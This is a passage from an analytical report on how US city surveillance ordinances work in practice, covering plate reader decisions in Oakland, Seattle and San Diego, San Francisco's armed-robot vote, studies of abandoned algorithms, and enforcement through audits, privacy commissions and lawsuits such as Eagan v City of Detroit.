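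The first of these amendments adds less than it seems to, because state and city law already prohibited sharing plate data with federal agencies. The audits and the two-key rule are more useful, since the known breach involved someone with legitimate access who ignored the law. The council also approved financial penalties for data breaches and unauthorised disclosure. Berkeley's staff copied this idea in the contract they negotiated a few months later, so one council's amendments can improve the terms another city gets from the same vendor.

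It is hard to know how much of this the commission caused. Its vote did not stop the purchase, and Rosenberg had expected the committee to approve the proposal anyway. But the commission's opposition and the tied committee vote gave supporters a reason to offer concessions. Brown's change of vote fits that explanation, though she may have had other reasons.

### Seattle's plate readers and cameras

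Seattle's Community Surveillance Working Group writes a civil liberties assessment of each technology before the council votes. Like Oakland's commission, it can only advise. In April 2019 it assessed the license plate readers on police patrol cars, which were collecting about 37,000 plates in 24 hours. The group wanted the city to use the readers only for criminal investigations and to keep the data for 45 days instead of 90.

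The policy that the council approved in early 2021 allowed access only for specific criminal investigations, but it kept the 90-day retention period. The city's chief technology officer replied that existing policy, training and technical limits were adequate. So the group may have obtained one of its two main requests, but not the shorter retention period, which would have reduced the amount of stored data.

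A larger disagreement followed over street cameras. In October 2024 the council approved police cameras in several areas and a real-time crime centre, an office where staff watch live video alongside other police data. The working group had opposed them. Supporters pointed to gun violence and a shortage of officers. Opponents doubted that cameras reduce violent crime and worried about who else might get the footage. In September 2025 the council voted 7–2 to extend the cameras to more neighbourhoods and connect the city's traffic cameras to the centre. By then concern about federal immigration enforcement had become a major objection, as it soon would be in Oakland.

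In both cities, the advisers' objections were mostly about what might happen to the data, while the council majorities were thinking mostly about crime. More detailed filings would not necessarily have changed these votes, because a council can understand a privacy risk and still accept it.

### San Francisco's armed robots

San Francisco's supervisors reversed themselves much faster, under a different law. A 2021 California law requires police to publish a policy for their military equipment and have the local governing body approve it. The equipment includes robots, which San Francisco's police already had for jobs such as bomb disposal.

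During the review, Aaron Peskin, a member of the Board of Supervisors, added a sentence to the draft policy prohibiting the use of robots as force against anyone. The police struck it out and proposed allowing robots to be used for deadly force when lives were at imminent risk and no other option would work. They said they had no plans to fit robots with guns, but might use one to carry an explosive charge to a violent suspect. Supporters saw this as a last resort in something like a mass shooting. Opponents feared it would make killing easier and the police would come to use it more widely.

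The board voted 8–3 on 29 November 2022 to approve the police wording. After protests and worldwide publicity, it voted on 6 December to prohibit deadly force by robots for the time being and sent the question back to committee.

The supervisors knew what the policy allowed when they first approved it; it was the public reaction that changed over the following week. San Francisco ordinances need two votes, and the second is usually a formality, but here it gave opponents a date to organise around. The publicity was also exceptional. A dispute about how long the police keep licence plate data is unlikely to attract reporters from abroad, even though it affects far more people than an armed robot would.

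### Better rules or easier purchases

Supporters of these laws can point to the drone conditions, the Chinatown cameras and Oakland's audits as improvements that probably would not have happened without a review. Critics see the same process as a way to legitimize purchases. CounterPunch's *Police Bureaucracy and Abolition* (2020) calls such reforms "pacification" and argues that they steer opponents into a bureaucratic procedure, then let the police say that the community controls surveillance. VICE's *Police Surveillance Can't Be Reformed. It Must Be Abolished* adds that easy legislative victories divert effort from more fundamental change and help entrench what activists want to dismantle.

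Michael Ford, a supporter of the review process who managed parking and mobility programmes for Oakland's transport department, provided some of the best evidence for its critics. He told Secure Justice that the process had helped his proposals "sail through the City Council with unanimous votes". But he also said that the required questions made his staff and vendors deal with matters they might have overlooked. A review can easily improve a proposal and also reduce resistance to it. That reduction is a problem only if the resistance was justified.

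The disagreement depends largely on what would have happened to these purchases without an ordinance. Critics could cite Oakland's Domain Awareness Center, a $10.9 million plan to connect more than 700 cameras and other sensors across the city. Staff worked on it from 2008 to 2013 with little public attention. After it came up at a public hearing, protests forced the council to restrict it to the port and airport. Critics could also cite Seattle, where the mayor ended a police drone programme after a similar outcry. Oakland had no surveillance ordinance at the time, and Seattle's first one passed only in 2013. Both reversals were larger than nearly any change that has come from formal reviews since.

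But these are only the cases that became public. In Chicago, the police bought cell-site simulators and other equipment partly with money seized in drug cases, which let them bypass the council's budget process. Council members did not know about the technology for four years, until activists began requesting records, according to *Local Police Surveillance*. Neither the council nor the public could therefore oppose the purchases when they happened.

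The critics' argument is therefore strongest for conspicuous systems, such as street cameras, which would attract opposition anyway and where a formal review may mainly provide reassurance. It is weaker for obscure ones, such as a forecasting feature inside a crime analysis tool. In *The Master's Tools and a Mission*, Southerland (2023) takes a middle position, wanting to abolish police surveillance technology and finding significant shortcomings in these laws, but still counting them among the tools that advocates should use.

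## When cities end a technology they had approved

A council that approves nearly every proposal can still end the use of a technology later, though no California council with a surveillance ordinance had done so by January 2022. San Diego adopted its ordinance later that year. On 16 November 2026 its council voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end police use of licence plate readers from Flock Safety. This is the clearest case so far of a council using an ordinance to shut down a large system. But more than 200 places without an ordinance have also dropped their plate readers since the start of 2025, so San Diego might have done the same without one.

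### San Diego's first streetlight cameras

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend about $30 million on new streetlights meant to save energy and gather data on traffic and parking. About 3,000 of them also had cameras. Even the police took well over a year to realise this, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026). The San Diego Union-Tribune article was reposted by PANA, an immigrant and refugee group that campaigned against the cameras. In 2018 the police began using the footage to investigate crimes, without the public's knowledge.

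Some of the footage later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man, but residents objected to a surveillance network that nobody had told them about. In January 2020 city staff brought a council committee a draft policy on streetlight data. The committee unanimously rejected it and asked for a broader law on surveillance technology, according to a San Diego City Council draft ordinance. The TRUST SD Coalition, an alliance of civil rights, immigrant and privacy groups, presented its own draft that July.

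Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered San Diego's first camera network turned off. The whole system was off by late summer 2020, two years before the city had an ordinance.

### An ordinance with a long grace period

In August 2022, the council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance, an approval law with a volunteer privacy commission called the Privacy Advisory Board. Before the final vote, the council voted 5–4 to amend the ordinance to cap legal fees at $15,000 and exempt city staff assigned to federal task forces. Council member Raul Campillo proposed both changes, according to the San Diego Reader.

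Departments had a year to get approval for technology they already used. The city then found more than 300 technologies that fit the definition, including Google Maps and email newsletter software. In 2023 the council extended the deadline by three years, to September 2026. By early 2024 only one technology, a new network of police cameras and plate readers, had completed the process, which took eight months (San Diego Union-Tribune, 2024).

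In January 2024 the council voted 6–2 to narrow the law. KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024) describes new exemptions for police databases and for security cameras that protect city property. Campillo added an exemption for software the police use to analyse data from tools that are already approved or exempt. Mayor Todd Gloria's office argued that the law was too broad. That objection is reasonable for tools such as newsletter software, which don't need a hearing. The exemption for analysis software is harder to defend, because new software can greatly change what the police learn from the same cameras. Martinez (2024), in *San Diego City Council Breaks TRUST*, criticised the council for cutting many of the law's transparency provisions.

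The amended text, San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024), also allows a slow review of older technology. After the board ranks the remaining items by their potential impact on civil rights, staff need to submit only one a month. At that pace, 60 items would take five years. But once an older technology reaches the council, the city must stop using it if the council has not authorised it within four meetings, a cut-off that San Francisco's ordinance lacks.

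### What the annual reviews revealed

San Diego's council approved the new network of 500 streetlight cameras with Flock plate readers in 2023, and the city published their locations. Under the ordinance, the police must file an annual report on each approved technology. The board then advises whether to continue, change or stop using it, and the council can keep, modify or rescind the use policy.

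San Diego's annual report must name every outside body that received data. San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025) disclosed that the police had shared plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies in a few serious cases, such as human trafficking. Times of San Diego counted ten instances involving Homeland Security Investigations and Customs and Border Protection. The police said none concerned immigration, and in May 2025, after guidance from the state's justice department, they ended all such sharing. San Francisco's annual reports no longer have to name recipients, so they could omit a similar case.

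The original report missed a larger problem, an error by Flock that let other California police agencies search San Diego's database from 29 December 2023 to 17 January 2024. The San Diego Police Department (2025) said it discovered this only after filing the report. The database received 12,914 searches in that period, according to Times of San Diego. So the report was accurate about the sharing police had chosen to do, but at first omitted access they had not noticed.

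In April 2025 the board criticised the limited and inconsistent performance measures in the police's general surveillance report, but it did not ask the council to remove the plate readers. In November it recommended approving the readers if the police made specific changes to their annual report on them (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025)). Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reports that the police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's recommendations, and that their chief said they had expanded audits and tightened the rules on sharing.

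Mayor Gloria credited the license plate readers with over 420 arrests and the recovery of over 440 stolen vehicles (Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader* (2025)). Some of those arrests would presumably have happened anyway. The mayor's claim that four homicide cases in 2024 could not have been solved without the readers is more relevant, but it rests on the city's own judgement.

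On 9 December 2025 the council reviewed 54 police technologies and voted 5–3 to keep using the plate readers, as Figueroa (2025) reported in *Split City Council Votes to Keep Surveillance Camera Network*. The review had led to better reporting and tighter rules.

### From renewal to shutdown in five months

A majority of the council voted again in June 2026 to continue the Flock contract. The local ACLU sued the city over the cameras in September. On 13 October council member Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the cameras, said he wanted them gone, mainly because of the fear that federal immigration enforcement was causing in the city. His switch gave opponents a majority, according to *Council Now Has Anti-Flock Majority* (McWhinney, 2026). Eight days later the council's budget committee voted to end the contract.

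Opponents now had five of the nine votes, enough to end the programme but one short of overriding a veto. Gloria still supported the readers and said in October that limiting them would make life easier for criminals.

The threat of a veto ended because of news on 12 November that police internal affairs investigators had used the readers to track an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. The police said they had used the readers in six investigations of alleged employee misconduct, and that their rules allowed this. Campillo and Marni von Wilpert then withdrew their support, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). The next day Gloria promised not to veto the council's decision. Council President Joe LaCava had moved the annual review forward from December to 16 November.

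At that meeting the council ended authorisation for the plate readers and, in a separate 5–2 vote, for the streetlight cameras. It kept dozens of other police technologies. By noon the next day, everyone in the police department except two administrators had lost access. The city asked Flock to erase all data that the police had not already saved as evidence.

### How much the ordinance contributed

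The ordinance gave the council a regular occasion to reconsider the system. LaCava could bring the review forward by a month because it was already due. But the council had another way to end the programme, since the budget committee's proposal to cancel the contract was already on its way to the full council. The mayor could have vetoed the cancellation too, as Bowen (2026) noted in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*.

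The annual report probably helped opponents by documenting that federal agencies had received data, though it is unclear how many votes this changed. Whitburn had worried about federal access since at least June 2025, but he still voted for the readers that December, when the disclosures were already public. The severity of immigration enforcement and its effect on his constituents seem to have changed his mind in 2026.

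The ordinance may not have covered the use that led Campillo and von Wilpert to switch. It exempts surveillance technology that the city uses for internal investigations of its employees. That exemption might apply to tracking the officer, though the victim was not under investigation as an employee. The annual report must include violations of the use policy, but the police believed this use was allowed, so they had no violation to report.

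Election turnover on the council probably mattered less than it might seem to, because all three members who switched had voted for the readers in 2025. Whitburn switched three weeks before the November 2026 election, which may have influenced him, though he cited immigration enforcement. Campillo and von Wilpert switched only after the election. Organised campaigning clearly mattered. The TRUST SD Coalition had fought the first cameras, helped write the ordinance and opposed the new network, and opponents dominated the public comments in November.

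The ordinance's most distinctive contribution may be that the police cannot simply buy plate readers from another company. San Diego's council withdrew its authorisation for the technology itself, not just one vendor's contract, so any replacement would need a new approval. When El Paso, Texas, which seems to have had no such rule, shut down its system, it voted separately to prohibit new cameras without the council's consent.

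San Diego would quite likely have ended the Flock contract even without the ordinance, perhaps a little later. The first network's history supports this, since the police used those cameras for about two years before the mayor shut them off, while the plate readers ran for nearly three years under annual review.

### Decisions on Flock in other cities

Cities with and without ordinances have made varied decisions about Flock. Oklahoma City's council voted 5–3 to renew its contract on 18 August 2026, although no resident spoke in favour of it. Smothers (2026) reports in *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras* that the council for the first time imposed detailed rules on police access to the data. So a city can use a contract to get some of what an ordinance would require.

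New Bedford, Massachusetts, passed a temporary ordinance in September to keep its Flock cameras off. One councillor said he wanted "tangible" regulation within months, not a permanent ban (Lennon 2026, *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*). *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee 2026) reports that Mountain View, California, ended its contract in February 2026 over unauthorised access to its data, and that Dunwoody, Georgia, was still using the cameras.

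The ordinance column below shows whether the city had a general surveillance ordinance at the time of the decision. "None known" is an inference, made because the city is absent from the usual lists or because it adopted basic oversight rules only afterwards.

| Place | Ordinance | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego | Yes | Ended plate readers, November 2026 |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | Yes | Ended Flock contract by September 2026 |
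| Oakland | Yes | Approved its own Flock contract, December 2025 |
| Berkeley | Yes | Extended contract for a year, refused expansion, 2026 |
| Mountain View | None known | Ended contract, February 2026 |
| El Paso, Texas | None known | Ended 150-camera system, September 2026 |
| New Bedford | None known | Kept cameras off temporarily, September 2026 |
| Oklahoma City | None known | Renewed with new rules, August 2026 |
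| Dunwoody | None known | Still using the cameras in mid-2026 |

Two of the four cities with ordinances ended their contracts, as did two of the five without one. The sample is far too small to compare the two groups, and it includes only cities whose decisions made the news.

### What a fuller count shows

The Institute for Justice (2026), a legal group that is suing two cities over plate readers, keeps the fullest list of local governments that have ended their plate reader contracts. As of 22 October 2026, it had recorded 284 that had cancelled their contracts or let them expire since the beginning of 2025, excluding those that only paused their cameras or changed vendors.

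A city does not need a surveillance ordinance to drop this technology. At most about 30 places had an ordinance in late 2026. Even if all of them were on the list of 284 cancellations, at least 254, or 89%, would have happened in places without one.

It could still make cancellation more likely, because places without ordinances vastly outnumber those with them. Flock had contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to Michigan Public, so 284 cancellations is equivalent to about 6% of its customers. San Diego and Cambridge make up about 7% of 30 places with ordinances. The two rates look similar, but the comparison is very weak:

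- One more cancellation among the places with ordinances would raise their rate by about three percentage points, and there may well be others. Boston, for instance, also has an ordinance, and Gioino (2026), in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, includes it among cities that suspended or ended contracts.
- Some places with ordinances may never have had plate readers, and the list of cancellations includes a few vendors other than Flock.
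- Organised local privacy groups, rather than the ordinances, may explain some of the cancellations.
- The decisions are not independent. Richmond, Virginia, will let its contract expire partly because the system became less useful after other local governments left it.

A study could find out which of the roughly 30 places with an ordinance had plate readers at the start of 2025, then compare those places with similar cities nearby. This would be a manageable project and much more informative than the available comparisons.

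In 50 of 89 entries on the list from September and October 2026, an elected council or board voted to end or defund the programme. In 22, a police chief, a sheriff or their department made the decision. (The list seems to include Newburgh, New York, twice, so these counts are slightly too high.) Councils can usually end a programme through their ordinary control of contracts and budgets.

Secure Justice counted 90 cancellations in August 2026, four times as many as in July, according to TechSpot. On 28 August the governor of Texas blocked state agencies from paying for Flock cameras, and three days later Florida barred plate readers from state highways. Both governors are Republicans, whereas much of the opposition in California had come from people worried about a Republican president's immigration policy. National news about misuse evidently persuaded people with different politics.

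In July the Los Angeles police announced that they would not renew their Flock contract, objecting to terms that gave the company ownership of the data. The announcement followed an audit by a city inspector general, according to The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026). The audit alleged that in two months the police had investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. The police were still negotiating with the company in September. Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) likewise credits cancellations in 2025 to audit findings, pressure from residents, and elected officials' recognition of the problem.

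### Why organisations abandon algorithms

Plate readers are only one technology, and an unusually conspicuous one. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) examined 40 algorithmic systems that critics had tried to end, from benefit calculators and police software to chatbots. They found cases through earlier research, three databases of AI incidents, consultations with experts, and extra searches for cases outside the United States and Europe. They built a timeline of each campaign from public documents, looked for recurring events, and stopped adding cases when new ones produced no new themes.

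At the time of the study, 24 of the 40 systems (60%) had been abandoned. This share is not an estimate of how often campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose well-documented cases that covered many fields. They also counted a product as abandoned if even one of its users had dropped it.

The campaigns typically went through six phases, though not always in order. People discovered the system or its harms, gathered evidence, publicised it, and argued with the owner. The owner or a public authority then made a decision, and any abandonment had after-effects, such as unresolved claims from people the system had harmed. Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems. Ending a system through courts or regulators took much longer, often years. In one Idaho case, lawyers for people receiving home care spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to reach a settlement.

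Seven factors affected whether an owner gave up a system, or how quickly:

- whether the people it affected used it directly, as with a chatbot, or were subject to it without necessarily knowing;
- what the owner hoped to gain from it;
- how many other processes depended on it;
- whether the public knew about it, and how early;
- whether outsiders could test it;
- how much press and public attention the criticism received;
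- whether lawmakers and regulators were willing to act.

A registry could help most with public notice. Pittsburgh tested predictive policing for over a year before the public learned of it. When owners announced a system before using it, as Missouri did with an algorithm for allocating home care, they sometimes dropped it before it could do harm. But notice alone did not reliably end systems. Oregon had been testing a tool for predicting child maltreatment for four years when the Associated Press published a critical story, and within two weeks the state decided to stop.

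The study supports the idea that information has to reach someone able to act on it, but it did not compare places with and without registries. It also relied on public accounts, so Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed undisclosed reasons such as cost.

San Diego's plate readers fit the findings fairly well. The city announced them before installing them, yet it took press coverage and a change in the political climate to end them. They were also easy to switch off, because the police could go back to investigating without them. A benefits agency that abandons its eligibility software has to find another way to decide thousands of claims, so a council vote to end such a system would be harder to carry out.

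Johnson and colleagues also found that abandoned products often reappear. The predictive policing company PredPol changed its name to Geolitica a month after Los Angeles police stopped using its product, and another company later acquired some of its technology. San Diego's withdrawal of authorisation is therefore more useful than a cancelled contract. Some councils without ordinances have also blocked replacements, but each needed a separate decision to do so. Englewood, Colorado, for instance, rejected a proposal to replace its Flock cameras with Axon ones.

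### Ordinances that came out of the dispute

In several places, controversy over plate readers led to the oversight law. Quincy, Massachusetts, had already deactivated its Flock cameras when its council passed a surveillance ordinance on 9 November 2026. Residents rallied outside the meeting, and one told Boston 25 News that he did not want the mayor to adopt new cameras "overnight". In Los Angeles, the Board of Police Commissioners now requires public input and its own vote before any new plate reader contract. San Diego's 2022 ordinance similarly grew out of a dispute over the city's first streetlight cameras.

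This makes it harder to measure what ordinances achieve. If a city that passed one after a scandal later cancels more technology than its neighbours, the cause may be the ordinance or the lasting distrust that produced it. The shutdown of Quincy's Flock cameras cannot be attributed to its ordinance. A better test will come when the police next ask for plate readers, after public attention has moved elsewhere.

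## Who enforces the filing duty

A surveillance ordinance can set a deadline for every filing and still leave nobody responsible for noticing when an agency misses one. Cities rely on five kinds of enforcement, often in combination:

| Possible enforcer | What it can compel |
|---|---|
| Administrative office | In San Francisco, very little. In San Jose, changes to a proposal or its rejection |
| Auditor or inspector general | Usually a written reply to recommendations |
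| Privacy commission | Nothing directly, but it can question officials in public and advise the council |
| Residents in court | An order to comply, if a judge finds that they may sue and that a remedy exists |
| Block on purchase or funding | A filing before the agency gets the new tool or the money |

### San Francisco's missing enforcer

San Francisco's Committee on Information Technology runs the approval process, but the ordinance gave it no authority to check that departments comply. The San Francisco Controller's Office found that nobody in the city monitored the rules on emergency use, complaints or publication. The committee told the auditors that it had received no extra money to administer the ordinance, so it reassigned one full-time employee to do so. When departments were about to miss the December 2019 deadline for policies on older technology, the committee gave them another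 90 days. After that it granted no formal extensions and concentrated on helping departments win the board's approval for their policies.

A department accused of breaking the ordinance investigates the complaint against it, then discloses the complaint and its response in its own surveillance report. If the department leaves the complaint out, the board, the committee and the public have no other way to learn of it. The auditors warned that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest.

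Departments filed some documents without anyone forcing them to. All 12 annual reports the auditors sampled were on time, though some contained almost nothing. In its report on shelter cameras, the homelessness department said they had been effective but gave no data. The sample included only departments that already had approved policies, and such a report carries very little risk for them. The lack of an enforcer probably matters more for a use policy on an old police tool, because the board might restrict or refuse the tool.

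### The city's response to the audit

The auditors made six recommendations in October 2025. The only one addressed to the Board of Supervisors was about matching scrutiny to risk. The Board rejected it, partly because the city had already updated the ordinance after Proposition E. The auditors replied that the update came after the period they had examined, and that they would revisit the question in a future audit.

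The City Administrator, who oversees the committee, accepted the other five. One was finished before the audit came out, because the administrator had formally designated the committee in September 2025 as the body that can issue standards for departments. The other four had deadlines in 2026:

- by 1 June, decide whether the committee has enough resources, and ask for more in the next budget if it does not;
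- by 1 June, send the board's clerk an analysis of other ways to run the oversight;
- by 1 July, publish rules or guidelines for departments;
- by 30 September, tell departments that their reports should show whether a technology's benefits justify its cost and the privacy risk.

It is unclear whether the city took any of these steps. None of them alone would let the committee stop a department from using a tool that has no policy.

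The auditors planned to check on progress every six months, but full audits will now happen once every five years instead of once a year. The board voted 7–4 for the change in July 2026 as part of a 362-page bill that cut many reporting duties, according to Mission Local (2026). The city attorney's office had prepared the bill with a Stanford lab, using AI to find redundant parts of the city code. Board member Jackie Fielder objected that frequent audits were crucial to civil liberties. Another member, Myrna Melgar, agreed with the substance but voted no because the bill combined too many policy decisions.

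The audits were not very timely even under the annual rule. The October 2025 audit examined annual reports for 2022 and 2023. But it also found that nobody was monitoring compliance, which the committee would not have learned from its own inventories. If the next audit comes five years later, the auditors may not reconsider risk tiers until about 2030.

### San Jose's privacy office

San Jose has no surveillance ordinance, but its Digital Privacy Office has more staff for this work than San Francisco's committee and much more power over departments. The office rates planning youth programmes as lower risk than detecting or punishing illegal acts, and anonymous data as lower risk than names, addresses or health records. If a proposal needs a use plan, San Jose's equivalent of a use policy, the department drafts it with the office. For a high-risk use, the two also meet residents in person,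 and the department writes a privacy review that goes to the City Manager's Office and then the city council. The department then reports every year on the measures in its plan.

The office can reject a use, or require changes to what data the department collects and what it does with them. It also checks compliance afterwards. For the 2023 reports on gunshot detection and licence plate readers, it reviewed access logs, system accuracy and programme summaries to verify that the police had followed their plans. New York's inspector general has never managed to complete a full check of this kind. However, the San Francisco auditors relied on San Jose's handbook, published reports and staff interviews, and did not test how strict its checks are.

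The main objection is that staff review is less democratic than a council vote. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, defending San Francisco's ordinance, stresses that the law made police get approval from elected officials before buying new tools. Residents can't vote a privacy officer out, and the officer works for the same city government as the department under review. San Jose's council considers high-risk uses, but the privacy office decides which uses those are.

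Residents of San Jose also have no surveillance ordinance to enforce in court. Opponents of the city's network of more than 500 license plate readers instead sued under the state constitution, arguing that police need a warrant to search the data. Menconi (2026) reports in *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* that a county judge dismissed their suit in October 2026. The judge followed an earlier appeals court ruling that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets. A separate federal case is continuing.

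The democratic objection is strong on whether a city should have plate readers at all, but much weaker on who should read the access logs, since few council members will ever read them. A city could keep the council vote and also employ people to check the logs.

### Oakland's commission and the missing reports

A privacy commission mostly enforces the filing duty by asking questions in public. At one meeting recorded by the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2025), members approved a group of annual reports but left out the one on the ATF, the federal firearms agency. They also questioned a police lieutenant about drone data before accepting the 2024 drone report. An agency that expects such questions has some reason to file a proper report, but the commission can't order it to.

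The dispute over Oakland's license plate readers made this weakness obvious. The commission recommended banning the readers because of missing reports and audits, but the police kept using them. In October 2022, council member Sheng Thao announced an agreement between the police chief and Brian Hofer, then the commission's chair (City of Oakland's *Council President Pro Tempore Sheng Thao Announces Agreement* (2022)).

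Oakland's council approved the compromise unanimously, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Oakland action on license plate readers tries to balance violent crime worries*. The police could keep using the license plate readers, but had to delete the data after six months instead of two years and report quarterly on how they used it. They also got $16,000 to upgrade their software so that it could produce the reports. Part of the original failure may therefore have been technical, and a fine would not have fixed that.

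### Who can sue, and the 30 days' notice

Eight of the 14 local laws that Fidler surveyed in 2020 gave residents some limited right to sue. Few were as broad as the right in the ACLU's template, and council minutes show that the right to sue was often among the most contested provisions.

San Francisco's ordinance lets "any person affected" by a violation sue. That person can ask a court to declare that the city broke the ordinance, forbid the conduct, or order the city to do its duty. The person must first notify the city in writing and give it 30 days to correct the problem, an arrangement lawyers call notice and cure. Only an uncorrected violation is grounds for a suit, according to a passage of the ordinance quoted by 48 Hills, a local news site.

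Notice and cure makes sense when a document is late, because the city can file it and avoid a lawsuit. It works less well when a use policy is missing. A department could submit a draft within 30 days but could not get it approved in that time, because the draft must be online for at least 30 days before the board considers it.

A successful plaintiff also recovers legal fees. In September 2025, Matt Dorsey and two other supervisors proposed ending fee recovery, as The Voice of San Francisco reported. Dorsey argued that the fees encouraged baseless suits, which had already cost the city hundreds of thousands of dollars, and rewarded the advocates who had written the law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation replied that the right to sue and recover fees was an important safeguard in a law the city had already weakened. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance*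 presents private suits as the fallback when a violation goes uncorrected. The other possible enforcers are a district attorney who works with the police and a city attorney who represents them.

A baseless suit should lose and therefore earn no fees, which weakens Dorsey's argument. The city still has to pay for its defence. But these cases take years, and few residents could afford to bring one without the prospect of fees.

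Residents have also sued in San Diego, where three people filed a complaint in December 2024 alleging that the city had used surveillance technology at Comic-Con and other events without the required approval (KPBS's *Lawsuit alleges San Diego's use of surveillance tech violates trust ordinance* (2024)).

### Private cameras at the 2020 protests

The first major test of San Francisco's ordinance concerned cameras the city did not own. During the protests over George Floyd's murder in May and June 2020, a business association in Union Square gave the police a live link to its network of more than 400 cameras. The board had not approved a policy for this. Three activists, represented by the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued in October 2020.

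ACLU of Northern California's *Williams v. City and County of San Francisco* (2020) describes the events as live mass surveillance of protesters, but the trial judge found that an officer had looked at the link several times to make sure no crowds were forming, and had seen no activity.

The city accepted that the activists were "affected" and could sue, but it won in February 2022. The police had also used the cameras during the Pride celebration in June 2019, a few weeks before the ordinance took effect. The judge ruled that this one event made the whole network an existing technology, which the police could keep using without prior approval until the board acted on a policy.

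The activists appealed, but in September 2022 the board approved a policy for police use of private cameras. In *Williams v. City of San Francisco* (2023), the California Court of Appeal dismissed the case as moot because the activists had asked only for a declaration and an order about future conduct, and that conduct was now legal. The court did not decide whether the police had broken the ordinance in 2020, and it ordered the activists to pay the city's costs of the appeal.

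The suit may still have helped produce the policy. The police began drafting it in September 2021, eleven months after the activists sued and in the same month that both sides asked the judge for a ruling. But the police also wanted live access to private cameras for ordinary crime, so they might have sought a policy anyway. If the suit did prompt them, the activists lost the case but got much of what the ordinance was meant to provide.

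### Secure Justice against San Francisco

In June 2023, the Court of Appeal doubted that disputes over older technology would remain frequent. That same month, the advocacy group Secure Justice sent San Francisco a formal notice alleging that the police had failed to submit the required policies and impact reports for older technology on time. Secure Justice sued in July 2024, after the 30-day notice period had passed.

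According to 48 Hills, the suit alleges that the police failed 42 times to give required notice. It also alleges that they evaded the ban on facial recognition by having other agencies run the searches, including the police in neighbouring Daly City. Biometric Update reports that the police had admitted getting around the ban six times and blamed most of these violations on two officers. Secure Justice says the practice was more widespread.

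The case was still pending in autumn 2025. The earlier ruling on the Union Square cameras may help the city, because it let the police keep using an older technology while they had no policy. But it did not decide whether a department can miss the separate deadline for submitting a policy, and missed deadlines are a large part of what Secure Justice alleges.

### Oakland's broken settlement

Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, has also sued Oakland twice. The first suit, in September 2021, alleged, among other things, that the police had shared license plate data in violation of state law and the city's surveillance ordinance. Hofer brought it while serving on the commission that reviewed the police's filings. Oakland settled in 2024 and promised to follow a revised police order on plate readers.

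In November 2025 Hofer and Secure Justice sued again, alleging that the city had been breaking the new rules "from the first day" (Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025)). These are allegations, and Hofer had recently resigned from the commission in protest at the city's direction. But if they are correct, more than four years of litigation produced a promise that takes another lawsuit to enforce. A settlement requiring regular outside checks of the access logs would probably have been more useful than a promise to obey an order.

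### Detroit's gunshot detectors

Detroit's case produced the clearest finding that a city broke its ordinance, but it also showed that such a finding may have little effect. Detroit police had used ShotSpotter in parts of two precincts since 2020. An ordinance that took effect in June 2021 requires a public report on any surveillance technology to be posted online at least 14 days before the hearings on its purchase. In 2022 the police asked the council to extend the ShotSpotter contract and expand the system to more areas.

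Council committees took up the requests in June and July without a report. On 12 September the council president asked for one, and the police chief supplied it two days later. The council approved the extension on 27 September, and the report went online the next day. The council approved the expansion on 11 October.

Residents and a nonprofit sued that November. The trial judge let both contracts stand but held that the residents had the right to sue. Nancy Parker, a lawyer at the Detroit Justice Center, told BridgeDetroit that this part of the ruling was "critical".

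A divided appeal court reversed part of that decision in October 2025. Swartzle (2025), in *Eagan v City of Detroit*, wrote for the two judges in the majority and decided four main points:

- **Coverage.** The city argued that ShotSpotter needed no new permission because it was already in place. The ordinance does waive permission for a new version of "previously approved" technology, but the majority read this as approval under the ordinance itself, which ShotSpotter had never had.
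- **Timing.** The report had to be online 14 days before every required hearing, so the city had broken the ordinance repeatedly.
- **Content.** Some answers were brief, but the report covered every required subject. The plaintiffs pointed to no standard in the ordinance that it failed to meet.
- **Standing.** The ordinance does not expressly let residents sue. Those who live where the sensors operate may do so anyway, because the surveillance affects them differently from other residents.

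The first point matters for other cities whose technology predates their ordinances. San Francisco's ordinance protects a tool that was in use before the law, but Detroit's, as the majority read it, requires the police to go through the full process when they extend the tool's contract.

In *Eagan v City of Detroit*, the third judge, Kelly (2025), dissented on standing. Kelly compared ShotSpotter to a person who hears a shot and calls the police, and noted that people from other precincts also pass through the covered areas. On this view, the residents lost only their chance to be properly informed, and everyone in Detroit lost that equally. This would make a breach of the filing duty nearly impossible to challenge, since a missing public document almost always affects everyone in the same way. The majority's rule has a gap too, since perhaps no resident could show a distinct interest if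 a system covered the whole city evenly.

Even the majority thought it "not at all clear that there is any remedy". The plaintiffs cited older Michigan cases in which courts had refused to uphold contracts made without competitive bidding. The majority hesitated to do the same, partly because the police had held public meetings about ShotSpotter. It also warned that officials can't treat such safeguards as technicalities, and sent the question back to the trial court. A council could avoid this uncertainty by stating in its ordinance that a contract signed without the report is void.

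The city's chief lawyer said the ruling did not void the use of ShotSpotter, according to BridgeDetroit. The $7 million expansion contract was already due to end on 30 June 2026. The council then voted 5–4 to renew the service for $2.1 million (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026), but only through March 2027 (Lewis, *City council approves extending ShotSpotter contract in Detroit through March 2027*, 2026). The police plan to seek bids for a replacement (The Detroit News, *Detroit police will request bids to replace ShotSpotter tech*).

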